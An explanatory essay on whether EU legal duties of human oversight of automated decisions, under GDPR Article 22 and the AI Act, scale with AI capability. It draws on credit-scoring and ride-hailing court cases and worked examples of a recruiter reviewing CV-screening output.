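# Legal duties of human oversight and whether they scale with AI capability

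## What do laws mean by human oversight, and what would it mean for it to scale?

In laws on artificial intelligence, human oversight means that a person supervises an automated system, approves what it does, or can reverse it. Several legal regimes require some form of it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a significant decision that a machine makes alone. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems are those in certain regulated products or on a list of sensitive uses. (An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, as the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* show.) A separate part of the Act places duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose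 models, which it identifies mainly by the computing power used to train them. For autonomous weapons, governments and campaigners argue over "meaningful human control", the standard that people must keep real influence over, and responsibility for, what a weapon does.

AI systems have become far more capable since lawmakers drafted most of these rules. Whether the duties keep pace depends first on what the human overseer is supposed to do.

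### A refused loan

A German bank refused a loan to a woman identified in court papers as OQ after SCHUFA, a private credit agency, sent it a negative score. SCHUFA's method assigns a person to a group with similar characteristics and predicts that the person will behave as the group has. According to Noguera's *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21* (2024), a bank employee made the final decision. But the German court that heard OQ's complaint found that a low score leads the bank to refuse the loan in almost all cases, which raises the question of what the employee added.

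*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine reasons why a regulator might want a person in an automated process. Some are modest, such as slowing a fast system down, preserving a job, or showing that somebody did something. The laws at issue here have three main aims: to catch the machine's errors, to protect the dignity of those affected and their right to be heard, and to keep somebody answerable for the result.

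Michigan's unemployment agency offers a drastic example of the need to catch errors. It used a system called MIDAS that flagged people for benefit fraud, sent them questionnaires, charged them and, if they didn't reply, began to take money from their wages and tax refunds, all without human involvement. A later audit found an error rate of 93%. Where a human reviewer took part, 44% of the fraud findings were still wrong. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap only roughly indicates how much the reviewers helped. MIDAS was so inaccurate that almost any attentive reader of the files would have reduced the errors.

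With a better machine the sum changes. Where a decision is a plain yes or no, a check raises accuracy only if the reviewer is right in more than half of the cases where reviewer and software disagree. Suppose that software gets 200 of 1,000 loan applications wrong, and that a clerk spots 60% of the wrong results but also overturns 4% of the correct ones. The clerk repairs 120 decisions and spoils 32, which leaves 112 errors in place of 200. Now put the same clerk behind software that errs only 50 times in 1,000. The clerk repairs 30 decisions, spoils 38, and the total rises from 50 to 58. For this clerk the break-even point lies at a software error rate of a little over 6%. (The example counts all errors as equally bad. A law that cares more about wrongful refusals than about wrongful approvals would weigh them differently and might keep the clerk for longer.)

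The argument from dignity does not depend on that calculation. In the strong form described by Crootof and colleagues, letting a machine decide something important about a person treats that person as an object, a bundle of data, while a human decision-maker shows respect simply by being human. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky has called this argument "neo-Luddite". In a weaker form, the human matters because they listen to the applicant, give reasons and consider circumstances that the software ignores. Competence with unusual cases matters here, but a clerk who would do worse than the software on a thousand ordinary files can still hear an objection and act on it.

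Some evidence suggests that people care who decides. Crootof and colleagues cite a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman in which people saw a legal decision as less legitimate as the AI's role in it grew. But whether the data was gathered for that decision or bought from a third party mattered far more than who or what made the decision. This is a reason to doubt that a human signature alone would reassure applicants.

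Crootof and colleagues accept that it is fair to hold a human answerable for a final decision if they have the "power, information, judgment, and time" to make it. None of those conditions requires the human to outperform the machine. Without them, the human becomes what M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang have called a "liability sponge", a person who takes the blame for an outcome they could not affect while those who designed or bought the system escape it.

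So of the three reasons for oversight, only error correction requires the human to judge better than the machine, at least when the two disagree. A more accurate system weakens that reason but not the other two.

The employee in OQ's case does poorly on all three. If a low score nearly always meant refusal, the employee corrected few scores, although this alone does not show how many needed correcting. The bank also could not explain the score. SCHUFA, citing trade secrecy, would not disclose which factors it used or how it weighted them, and the German court noted that the bank did not have this information either. SCHUFA maintained that its clients made the actual decisions, so formal responsibility lay with people who could not see how the score was calculated. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing such a score is itself an automated decision when a lender draws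 strongly on it.

### The gate and the switch

People often describe someone in the employee's position as a "human in the loop", a phrase that *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces to three fields. In aviation, the human is there to prevent accidents. In the debate on autonomous weapons, the human authorises consequential acts. In machine learning, the human's responses help to train the system. A lawyer and an engineer can therefore use the phrase for quite different arrangements.

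Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose replacing the picture of a loop with a causal test. The test is whether the process would still produce a decision that takes effect if the human's contribution were removed. If it would not, the human is in the loop and works as a gate. If the decision takes effect by default but the human can prevent, change or override it, the human is on the loop and works as a switch. A bank has a gate if its refusal letters wait for a clerk's approval, and a switch if they go out at five o'clock unless a clerk holds one back. Baum and Laux regard this as a difference in kind, though it looks like one small step among many on an older, widely used scale of automation. At level 5 of that scale the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 the human has a limited time to veto.

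A mandatory sign-off is a gate even when it has become routine, so a clerk who approves every file unread is still in the loop. Having a human in the loop therefore guarantees very little. Whether a human is in the loop also depends on where one draws the boundary of the process. The bank employee was a gate in the bank's decision on OQ's loan, but the Court of Justice drew the boundary around producing the score, in which no bank employee had any part.

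Baum and Laux treat oversight as a demanding form of being on the loop. An overseer must be prepared and positioned to monitor the system and to intervene in ways that substantially reduce its risks. The overseer may intervene while a decision is pending or through a later review that changes how the system behaves next time. People may even intervene beforehand by setting limits, a possibility that *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) explores for systems that act on their own.

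On this basis, Baum and Laux read the two European provisions as requiring different things. GDPR Article 22 concerns decisions "based solely on automated processing", and its natural meaning is that a human must take part in the decision, acting as a gate. AI Act Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee the system, which calls for a working switch. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) also reads Article 14 as requiring that a human be able to override the system, not that one be present. Baum and Laux conclude that a good switch may protect people better than a gate where the human approves everything.

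The contrast Baum and Laux draw is helpful and captures the general tendency of each provision, but neither full text fits it throughout. Where the GDPR permits a fully automated decision by contract or consent, it gives the person a right to obtain human intervention and contest the result, which allows correction after the machine has decided. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the consolidated text of the provision, includes a case where human confirmation must come before action. Those who use remote biometric identification may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some policing and border uses.

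Regulators also reject nominal human involvement under the GDPR. Privacy International (2017), commenting on draft EU guidelines, endorsed their statement that a company cannot escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". The guidelines contrasted a loan that a human decides on the basis of an automated profile with one that an algorithm decides without meaningful human input. OQ's loan falls between the two. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises the EU institutions' own use of personal data, takes a similar view. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) treats a process as equivalent to an automated one when the operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. A rule limited to solely automated decisions still gives organisations a reason to pretend that a human was involved, which is the subject of *Humanwashing* (2026).

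### Capability, autonomy and use

Discussions of "more powerful AI" tend to run together three properties that the law treats differently. Capability is what a system is able to do, whatever anyone uses it for. Autonomy is how far it acts without a person deciding or approving each step, and the people who design and deploy the system choose it. Use-case risk attaches to the purpose, such as credit or hiring. A bank can change any one of them and leave the other two alone:

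| | System | Human role | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Small machine-learning model that ranks customers by financial record | Clerk approves each result | Consumer loans |
| More capability | Large language model that reads letters and bank statements and can also write software | Clerk approves each result | Consumer loans |
| More autonomy | The small model | Results take effect at once; clerk can reverse them | Consumer loans |
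| Less use-case risk | The small model | Clerk approves each result | Choosing who receives a branch newsletter |

Using the bank's model for the newsletter instead of for checking a person's creditworthiness takes it off the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. Removing the clerk's approval matters under GDPR Article 22. Replacing the small model with the large one is by far the biggest technical change in the table, but it does not by itself bring the bank under either oversight duty or release it from one.

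A system can act autonomously with very little capability. A simple rule that rejects every applicant below a certain income can refuse loans without human review, and the EDPS includes such rule-based systems in its account of automated decisions. Conversely, a very capable model may be used only to draft suggestions that a person then accepts or discards. In practice, autonomy and capability tend to rise together, because a firm that trusts a system's work has less reason to pay someone to approve it. But the firm still decides how much autonomy to give the system, and a regulator can act on that decision without measuring capability.

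### Three ways in which a duty could scale

Coverage is the question of whether more capable systems fall under an oversight duty. A law that applies to listed uses, such as loan scoring, will cover a weak model used for that purpose but not a highly capable one that sorts newsletters. Such a law is harder to apply to general-purpose systems, whose developers may not have any single use in mind. A law that sets a capability threshold will cover any model above it, whatever its use, but will not necessarily require a human overseer.

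Strictness is how much the duty demands for the systems it covers. Both the AI Act and the EDPS favour a sliding scale, but neither makes the duty stricter merely because a model has improved. Under Article 14 of the Act, oversight measures must be commensurate with the risks, the level of autonomy and the context of use. The EDPS (2026), in a checklist on human intervention, recommends more formal and robust oversight for processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk, and allows lighter arrangements elsewhere. Capability can still affect strictness indirectly. Under Article 14, overseers should understand the system's "capacities and limitations", as far as is appropriate and proportionate, and a system with more capacities gives them more to understand. A new ability may also create a new risk, which the oversight measures would then have to match.

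Effectiveness is whether the human check still works, and legislators cannot secure it by drafting alone. A statute could cover every advanced system and impose heavy duties on each, while the people who carry out those duties catch fewer and fewer mistakes. Lisanne Bainbridge described the difficulty in a 1983 paper on industrial automation, which the EDPS quotes. Engineers install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job well. The loan clerk who did more harm than good when checking the better software was in that position. Autonomy adds a separate problem, because a system that acts quickly and at scale can finish before anyone can stop it, even if the person on duty would have recognised the mistake.

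## What does the EU AI Act require of human overseers?

The AI Act places duties on the provider and the deployer of an AI system, but none on the overseer personally. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system, which develops it and sells it under its own name, to build it so that people can oversee it. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign suitable people to oversee it. An employee who approves a bad decision may be disciplined at work but does not breach either article.

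For example, an employer might use software that compares CVs with job descriptions and proposes 400 rejections a day. If a single recruiter must confirm every rejection before the applicant is told, a seven-hour day without breaks allows 63 seconds per applicant. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use, so both articles will cover this tool once they apply.

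### Building for oversight

Article 14(1) requires high-risk AI systems, including their interfaces, to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The Act does not define "effectively", but much of the rest of the article seems meant to clarify the term.

Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, on matters such as data quality and accuracy. It must cover both the system's intended purpose and "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The Act's definition of such misuse, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, includes misuse resulting from foreseeable human behaviour. It is foreseeable, for example, that a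 tired recruiter will tick a whole page of rejections at once, so a vendor that supplied a "confirm all" button would have to explain how anyone could oversee the tool effectively with it.

As described earlier, paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to be commensurate with a system's risk, autonomy and context of use, but not with its capability. The provider can build the measures into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, hiring software might offer three settings: it ranks applicants, proposes rejections for the recruiter to confirm, or sends rejections itself at midnight unless the recruiter has held them back. As the employer moves from ranking to automatic rejection, paragraph 3 requires stronger measures, even though the model is the same. Installing a far more powerful model at the same setting would not by itself require stronger measures.

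The duty might even become lighter for a more capable system. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A better model that wrongly rejects fewer people lowers that probability, so less oversight would be commensurate with the risk. The vendor would need evidence that errors had fallen and that the new model had not introduced others.

The provider must work out the oversight measures before selling the system, but the level of autonomy may depend on the customer. In its guide to Article 14, Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA, 2025) lets the deployer choose the level of autonomy and expects the provider to supply the technical means for each level. An employer that switched to midnight rejections against the vendor's instructions would breach Article 26, which requires deployers to take measures to ensure that they follow the instructions for use.

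### Sixty-three seconds

Paragraph 4 lists five abilities that the provider must give overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate". The recruiter's workload affects some of these abilities much more than others.

Under point (a), overseers must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and to watch for anomalies and unexpected performance. The recruiter can learn about the limitations in training, before reviewing begins, but monitoring is harder. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that extracts information from each CV, converts it into numerical form, scores the match with the job and draws up a shortlist, from which a recruiter chooses. Suppose the extraction step garbles CVs laid out in two columns, and this causes eight of the day's 400 rejections. The recruiter would see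 one roughly every 50 minutes, and each would look like an applicant with gaps in their employment history.

Nobody is likely to find that fault by reading files one at a time. A chart of rejection rates by layout or language would reveal it much sooner. The vendor can build the chart, but the recruiter needs time to look at it. An hour a day of monitoring cuts the time per applicant to 54 seconds.

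The vendor may not know all the limitations either. If it built the tool on another company's language model, the model's developer has to give the vendor only high-level documentation, which is less than the developer must give the authorities. Under the Act, the two companies are supposed to fill the gap by written agreement, but Punzi and colleagues observe that model developers usually have more bargaining power than the firms that build on their models.

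Point (b) requires the provider to enable overseers to "remain aware" that they may rely too much on the output (automation bias). This is a weaker duty than enabling them to resist doing so. A recruiter can be aware of the risk whether they spend 63 seconds or three reviewing an output, and a notice on the screen might satisfy the wording.

AESIA recommends a tougher measure, a "forced error" mode in which the software deliberately produces wrong outputs so that the deployer can see whether staff notice. The provider builds this mode, and the deployer uses it for training and before launch. AESIA would confine it to test environments, since a planted error in live use could lead to a real one. This restriction is sensible, but it limits what the employer learns. A recruiter who spots a planted error among a dozen files on a training day may still miss one in the 380th file of a workday.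 The employer would learn more from a full day's test at 63 seconds per file.

**Interpreting the output, point (c).** A score of 41 out of 100 could be a probability, a rank or a measure of similarity between two texts, and the recruiter has to know which. A good interface can help the recruiter check more in 63 seconds. Both AESIA and Punzi and colleagues suggest counterfactuals, which show what change to an application would have changed the result. If the screen shows that the applicant would have passed with a driving licence, the recruiter can check the CV for one in ten seconds.

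But the explanation has to be correct. With a closed model, the vendor cannot inspect the inner workings and has to infer them from outside, for example by deleting items from a CV and seeing how the score changes. The vendor can examine more of an open model.

**Disregarding, overriding or reversing, point (d).** An override button is easy to build, but using it takes time, because a recruiter who disagrees with the software will normally have to write down why, while one who agrees only clicks. If a recruiter has seven hours to review 400 files and overrides a tenth of the proposals at four minutes each, the overrides take 160 minutes and leave about 43 seconds for each of the other 360 files. Each correction therefore leaves less time for finding other mistakes. Reversal can also get harder with time, since a recruiter can withdraw a rejection letter but cannot easily reopen a job that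 someone else has accepted.

**Stopping the system, point (e).** Overseers must be able to intervene or to halt the system in a safe state, with a stop button or something similar. This can be a hard engineering problem for a machine that moves or administers drugs. A CV tool is simpler to stop, because no letters go out and the applications wait. But recruiters must then read the applications themselves. If reading a CV properly takes five minutes, the 400 applications a day that the tool would have proposed to reject need more than 33 hours of work, or nearly five recruiters. A recruiter who knows this will hesitate to stop the tool.

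The vendor could probably defend this tool on all five points. Paragraph 4 requires the tool to enable the recruiter to do certain things, and a well-designed tool would enable a recruiter with fewer files to do them. Article 14 sets no minimum time per decision, maximum caseload or share of errors that the overseer must catch.

The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" also leaves open whether every system needs all five abilities, how fully the overseer must have each one, and which considerations the provider should weigh against each other. A vendor might argue that an individual explanation for each of 400 applicants costs too much, while a rejected applicant might argue that a job is worth the expense. In most cases the provider will answer these questions first, in its own assessment of whether the system complies. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*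 (2026), which amended the Act, indicates that among the listed high-risk uses only biometric systems currently involve outside assessment bodies.

### Two people for one match

Only paragraph 5 of Article 14 specifies a number of overseers. It requires two people to check the results of remote biometric identification, such as a match between a face on camera and a database. Both need competence, training and authority.

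The requirement that the two reviewers confirm the match separately is important. If each reviewer accepts one false match in five and they judge independently, both will accept only one in 25. If one sees the other's answer and copies it, the rate stays at one in five, and the second reviewer catches no additional errors.

Police, migration, border and asylum authorities are exempt from the two-person rule where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The exception therefore applies where a false match can do the most damage, because people can lose their liberty or their right to stay in a country. Article 26 restores some protection by banning police from taking decisions with adverse legal effects based solely on the output of a system that identifies people after the event, for instance from recorded footage. The wording of this ban seems to allow a decision based on the output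 and one officer's judgement. Police also generally need authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority, in advance or within 48 hours, when they use such a system to search for a particular suspect.

### The employer's share

The Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* page reproduces Article 16, which makes the provider responsible for meeting the requirements of Article 14. The employer is responsible for the recruiter's working conditions. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

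These requirements come close to the conditions under which Crootof and colleagues thought it fair to hold a person answerable for a decision: power, information, judgment and time. Authority corresponds to power, and competence and training should supply judgment and some of the information. Time has no clear counterpart. An authority could read "necessary support" to include it, and probably should when faced with the recruiter's 63 seconds, but the article does not mention caseloads. It also leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when carrying out the oversight measures the provider indicates.

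A vendor could narrow that freedom through its instructions. If they set a limit of 80 files per recruiter per day as an oversight measure, an employer that assigned 400 would struggle to show that it had used the tool as instructed. But such a limit would make the product more expensive to use than a rival's, so the vendor has a commercial reason to leave it out.

Deployers must also monitor the system in operation. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk of the kind defined in the Act, they must suspend it and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. They must immediately report serious incidents, which include breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights. If the tool had been rejecting applicants because of their ethnic origin, that could qualify. Banks fulfil the monitoring duty by complying with the internal governance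 rules in financial services law, but the bank in OQ's case would still have to assign competent overseers to a high-risk system.

Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, as far as they control them. AESIA advises recording both the action the system proposed and the one the human finally took. If these records included times, an inspector could work out how often the recruiter disagreed and how long each decision took. Four hundred confirmations a day with no overrides would be a reason to look further, but not proof that nobody was reading, since the software might be very good.

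Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. Deployers of listed high-risk systems that make or assist decisions about people must also tell those people. Our rejected applicant should therefore learn that software was involved, but not necessarily that a person spent only a minute checking its output.

The vendor or the employer can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for a breach. Agent Liability EU, a compliance guide, says these fines apply to the duty to assign competent overseers. For a large company the maximum is the higher figure, so a group with a turnover of €2 billion risks a fine of up to €60 million. Under the 2026 amendment, the maximum for companies just above the small-business threshold is the lower figure. Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* page gives the maximum for prohibited AI practices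 as €35 million or 7% of turnover.

### A later start

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as recruitment, and a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amending regulation moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council justified the delay by saying that technical standards, official guidance and national authorities were late, which would have made compliance much more expensive.

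If a system is already on the market before the relevant date, the Act will cover it only if its design later changes significantly. New copies of the same type and model are also exempt. A vendor that first sells its CV tool in November 2027 can keep selling it without meeting Article 14 as long as the design stays essentially the same. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

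Older tools built on language models may not stay exempt from the oversight duty for long. Replacing a tool's model with a much stronger one would presumably count as a significant change of design, although the regulation does not address this, and could then bring the tool under the duty. A change that made the tool weaker could have the same effect, because the trigger would be the change in design.

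The amendment also loosened some rules. The Commission can limit particular requirements, including Article 14, for some regulated products where product law already gives equivalent protection. Machinery is no longer directly subject to the Act's high-risk rules, and the Commission must write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by August 2028. The general duty to ensure that staff understand AI is now a duty to take measures that support their understanding, without having to guarantee any individual's level of understanding, but deployers of high-risk systems must still assign oversight to competent people.

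### Standards and official advice

Technical standards are supposed to clarify much of what Article 14 leaves vague. Once the EU has published a harmonised standard's reference in its Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The relevant standard for human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. DIN, the German standards body, published the German edition, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October.

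The draft addresses several of the recruiter's problems. It has clauses on the timeframe for reacting, overload, testing for automation bias, and cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. For biometric systems, it covers reviewers' independence and technical means of blocking unreviewed matches. It divides oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. It has no separate category for approving every decision in advance, which fits Baum and Laux's view that Article 14 mainly requires a working switch.

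According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page, the standard is primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so it will help the vendor more than the employer deciding how many recruiters to hire. It may arrive fairly quickly after the consultation, because CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European standards organisations, adopted an exceptional procedure to speed up their AI standards. A draft that does well in consultation can skip the final formal vote. In that case, any comments they receive have to wait for the next version.

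The Commission's own guidance is further behind. It released the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) in May, after missing a February deadline, and they deal only with whether a system is high-risk. Guidelines on the requirements themselves, and on the duties of providers and deployers, are still to come. The amended Act obliges the Commission to issue guidance on Articles 14 and 26 among others, but sets no date for it. (Guidance on the overlap with product law does have a deadline, 1 August 2027.)

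In the meantime, companies can turn to national advice such as AESIA's guide, which grew out of a Spanish pilot scheme and is not legally binding. Parts of the guide are already out of date. It refers to a single draft standard for logging, transparency and human oversight, but the part of CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) that went out for comment in May covers only logging.

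In its guide, AESIA generally recommends that in high-risk uses a person approve each action before it takes effect, even when there are many. It is wary of letting the system act first and correcting it afterwards, because harm to people's rights can be hard to undo. In one of its examples, a doctor approves every dose from an insulin pump. The advice makes sense there because insulin can't be removed once injected. In another, a system proposes welfare payments and an official approves each amount.

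This goes further than Article 14, which requires advance approval only in the biometric case, and it again leaves the recruiter with 63 seconds per file. Suppose 20 of the 400 rejections are wrong and the recruiter, at that speed, catches a quarter of them, or five. In the same time, the recruiter could spend five minutes on each of 84 files and catch 80% of the errors among them. If the employer picks the 84 at random, they will contain about four wrong rejections and the recruiter will catch about three, fewer than before. If it picks borderline cases and these contain 12 of the errors, the recruiter will catch nine or ten.

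So checking only some decisions can be safer than checking all of them, if the employer can tell where the mistakes are likely to be. But under the selective scheme nobody would look at the other 316 rejections before they took effect, and the GDPR restricts such decisions.

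## When does the GDPR forbid a decision made by a machine alone?

Under the selective scheme, 316 people a day would receive a rejection that no recruiter had read. Article 22 of the GDPR has restricted such decisions since May 2018, so the employer must address it well before the AI Act's oversight duties begin.

Article 22 covers cases that meet three conditions: there is a decision about a person, it is "based solely on automated processing", and it has legal effects for that person or affects them in a similarly significant way. None of these conditions depends on the system's capability.

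The 316 rejections are clearly decisions. They are also significant enough for the rule to apply, because the GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example, alongside the automatic refusal of an online credit application. (In joint guidelines of 2018, the data protection authorities add university admissions and access to health services, and regard most targeted advertising as too trivial.) And the rejections are made "solely" by a machine. The recruiter reads the other 84 files and may watch a chart of the rest, but the rule applies to each decision separately, so reading one applicant's file does not make the decision about another any less automated. Checking a selection may still be sensible oversight of the tool, and may well satisfy Article 14.

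### Three exceptions

Article 22 allows such decisions in three situations. One is when the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person. The authorities read "necessary" strictly, so automation does not qualify if a less intrusive method would work. As an example of necessary automation, they describe an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications and cannot practically find suitable candidates without an automatic first sift. Our employer would struggle to make that argument, because reading all 400 files properly would take about five recruiters, which is expensive but possible.

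The person's explicit consent is another exception. Consent must be free, but an applicant who has to tick a box to be considered at all has little choice. Finally, EU or national law may authorise the decision, provided that it also protects the person's rights. The preamble gives the monitoring of tax evasion as an example. If the decision is based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, the organisation also needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

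An employer that relies on contract or consent must give the applicant at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express a point of view and to contest the decision. The authorities expect the reviewer to reassess all the relevant data, including anything the applicant has added. Where a law authorises the decision, the legislature chooses the safeguards, which may differ from these.

These rights help only people who use them. In the earlier example, 20 of the day's 400 rejections were wrong, and a recruiter who skimmed every file caught five. If one in ten wrongly rejected applicants complains, the recruiter can correct two of those errors. But an applicant who complains can supply facts that were never in the CV, which no advance check would have revealed.

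### A ban or a right to object

Article 22 descends from Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive, which took up an idea from a French law of 1978. The Directive covered only processing meant to evaluate aspects of a person, such as creditworthiness or performance at work. The GDPR dropped that limit. When the European Commission explained its draft of the Directive in 1992, it was as concerned about deference to machines as about full automation. It worried that computer output has "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character", and that a human decision-maker might give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility.

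Like its predecessor, Article 22 gives a person "the right not to be subject to" a solely automated decision, and lawyers long disagreed about what kind of right this is. The legal scholar Luca Tosoni argued in 2021 that it is a right to object, which has no effect until somebody uses it. The article's position supports this reading, because it is in the GDPR's chapter on individual rights, directly after the right to object to data processing. In a directive on police data adopted on the same day as the GDPR, the EU also told member states to prohibit solely automated decisions unless a law authorised them, which suggests that legislators would have worded Article 22 as a prohibition if they had wanted one.

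The data protection authorities nevertheless read the article as a ban. Their best argument is that if companies could automate decisions until somebody objected, they would not need the exceptions for a contract, a law or explicit consent. The consent exception would be especially odd, since it would mainly stop people from objecting to something they had agreed to, and they can withdraw consent anyway.

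The EU's Court of Justice settled the matter in December 2023, in a case OQ brought against the German state of Hesse over the SCHUFA score. It held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. This matters for the 316 applicants because few of them would know that a machine had rejected them, so few would object. Under a ban, the employer breaks the law on the first night unless an exception applies, and risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

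### When a person counts as involved

An organisation that qualifies for no exception can instead involve a human in the decision. The authorities require this person's oversight to be meaningful, not "just a token gesture". The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

This test differs from the causal one described earlier. Baum and Laux count a clerk as a gate if the process needs the clerk's signature, however routine the signing has become. The authorities would treat the same clerk as absent, because in their view a decision is still solely automated if someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result. So Article 22 calls for a person whose approval the process needs and who might sometimes withhold it.

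The recruiter with 63 seconds per file has the authority to change a result and perhaps the competence. But if reading a CV properly takes five minutes, the recruiter can hardly consider all the relevant data in about one. The employer could therefore have the recruiter confirm all 400 rejections and still be accused of letting a machine make them. With only one recruiter, checking every rejection is legally doubtful, and checking only some is unlawful unless an exception applies, even though checking fewer may catch more mistakes.

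The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a demanding version of this test on 4 April 2023, in cases that drivers based mainly in Britain had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had shut some of the drivers out of its app after its systems pointed to fraud. It argued that these decisions were not automated, because specialist employees had examined each case and two of them had to agree. A lower court had accepted this argument in 2021, but the appeal court found that the human involvement had been little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown that its employees made a real contribution, and the drivers had no chance to give their side before they lost their work.

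The Amsterdam judges wanted to know what Uber's two reviewers had done, even though requiring two people to agree seems like a strong safeguard. The AI Act requires something similar for biometric matches. The judges also expected Uber to prove what the reviewers had done, which is sensible because a driver cannot see what happens in an Uber office. An employer that wanted to rely on its recruiter's review would need records showing what the recruiter read and how often the review led to a different result.

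In the Ola case, the court counted more than dismissals as automated decisions. Ola scored the probability that a driver was committing fraud, and the judges treated this score as itself an automated decision that drivers were entitled to information about. Eight months later, the Court of Justice reached a similar result for credit scores.

### The score as the decision

OQ had asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held and to delete anything incorrect. SCHUFA supplied the score and a general outline of its method. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse declined to take the matter further, and OQ sued. The administrative court in Wiesbaden then asked the Court of Justice whether Article 22 applied to SCHUFA, given that the banks made the final decision.

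The Court found all three conditions met. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of calculating somebody's creditworthiness. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated profiling. For the effect on OQ, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score leads a bank to refuse the loan in almost all cases. It concluded that a credit agency itself makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which somebody else "draws strongly" to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person scored.

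The judges reasoned that a narrower reading would leave a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could ask only the bank for an explanation, and the bank did not know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score. SCHUFA did know, but it would owe no explanation because it would not have made a decision. Two companies could therefore avoid the rule by dividing work that would be subject to it if either company did everything itself.

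After the ruling, SCHUFA needs an exception for its own part in the process. The Court left it to the Wiesbaden judges to decide whether a provision of German law on credit scoring could supply one, and those judges had serious doubts that the provision was compatible with the GDPR. An agency also cannot tell from its own work whether it is making decisions, because that depends on how each bank uses the score. The same score is a decision at a bank that refuses everybody below a certain number, but not at a bank that treats it as one consideration among many.

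The Court did not define "strongly." A score that determines almost every refusal is enough, but one that a lender only glances at after deciding presumably is not. Most lending probably falls between these two cases.

### What the applicant is entitled to know

Whether Article 22 covers a decision also matters for explanations, because the GDPR gives people "meaningful information about the logic involved" primarily where it does. The Court of Justice explained what that phrase means in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that CK was not creditworthy enough. The agency cited trade secrets and did not want to reveal how it had reached that result.

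The Court held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to CK's data. Neither the algorithm nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, because an ordinary person could not follow them. It could be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result, which is the kind of counterfactual that helped the recruiter in the earlier example. If an agency believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to the authority or court, which then weighs protection of the secret against the person's interest in an explanation. National law cannot impose a blanket ban on disclosure.

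A better model can make it harder for the company that uses it to explain a decision. With a ten-item scorecard, the company can answer CK by showing the arithmetic. With a large model that reads letters and bank statements, the company can run the case again with a higher income, but the effect of income may depend on everything else in the file, so one counterfactual may mislead. The authorities state in their guidelines that complexity is no excuse for leaving people uninformed. A language model can also write a fluent account of its own reasons, but the Court requires the principles "actually applied", and nothing guarantees that the model's account describes them.

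### Does the rule cover more as systems improve?

Article 22 contains no test of how good a system is, but since the SCHUFA judgment its coverage has depended partly on how far people follow the system's output. People tend to follow a system that is usually right, so a lender that buys a more accurate score will probably rely on it more, and at some point the score will determine the outcome. If so, Article 22 covers more systems as they improve, even without amendment.

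People can often agree with a score without relying on it, which weakens this argument even though it fits the Commission's worry of 1992. Suppose a loan officer decides every application before looking at the score and is right 90% of the time. If the score is right 80% of the time, and the two make their mistakes independently, they will agree in 74% of cases. If a new score is right 98% of the time, they will agree in 88%, though the officer works exactly as before. A court that looked only at the rate of agreement would wrongly conclude that the officer had come to rely on the score more.

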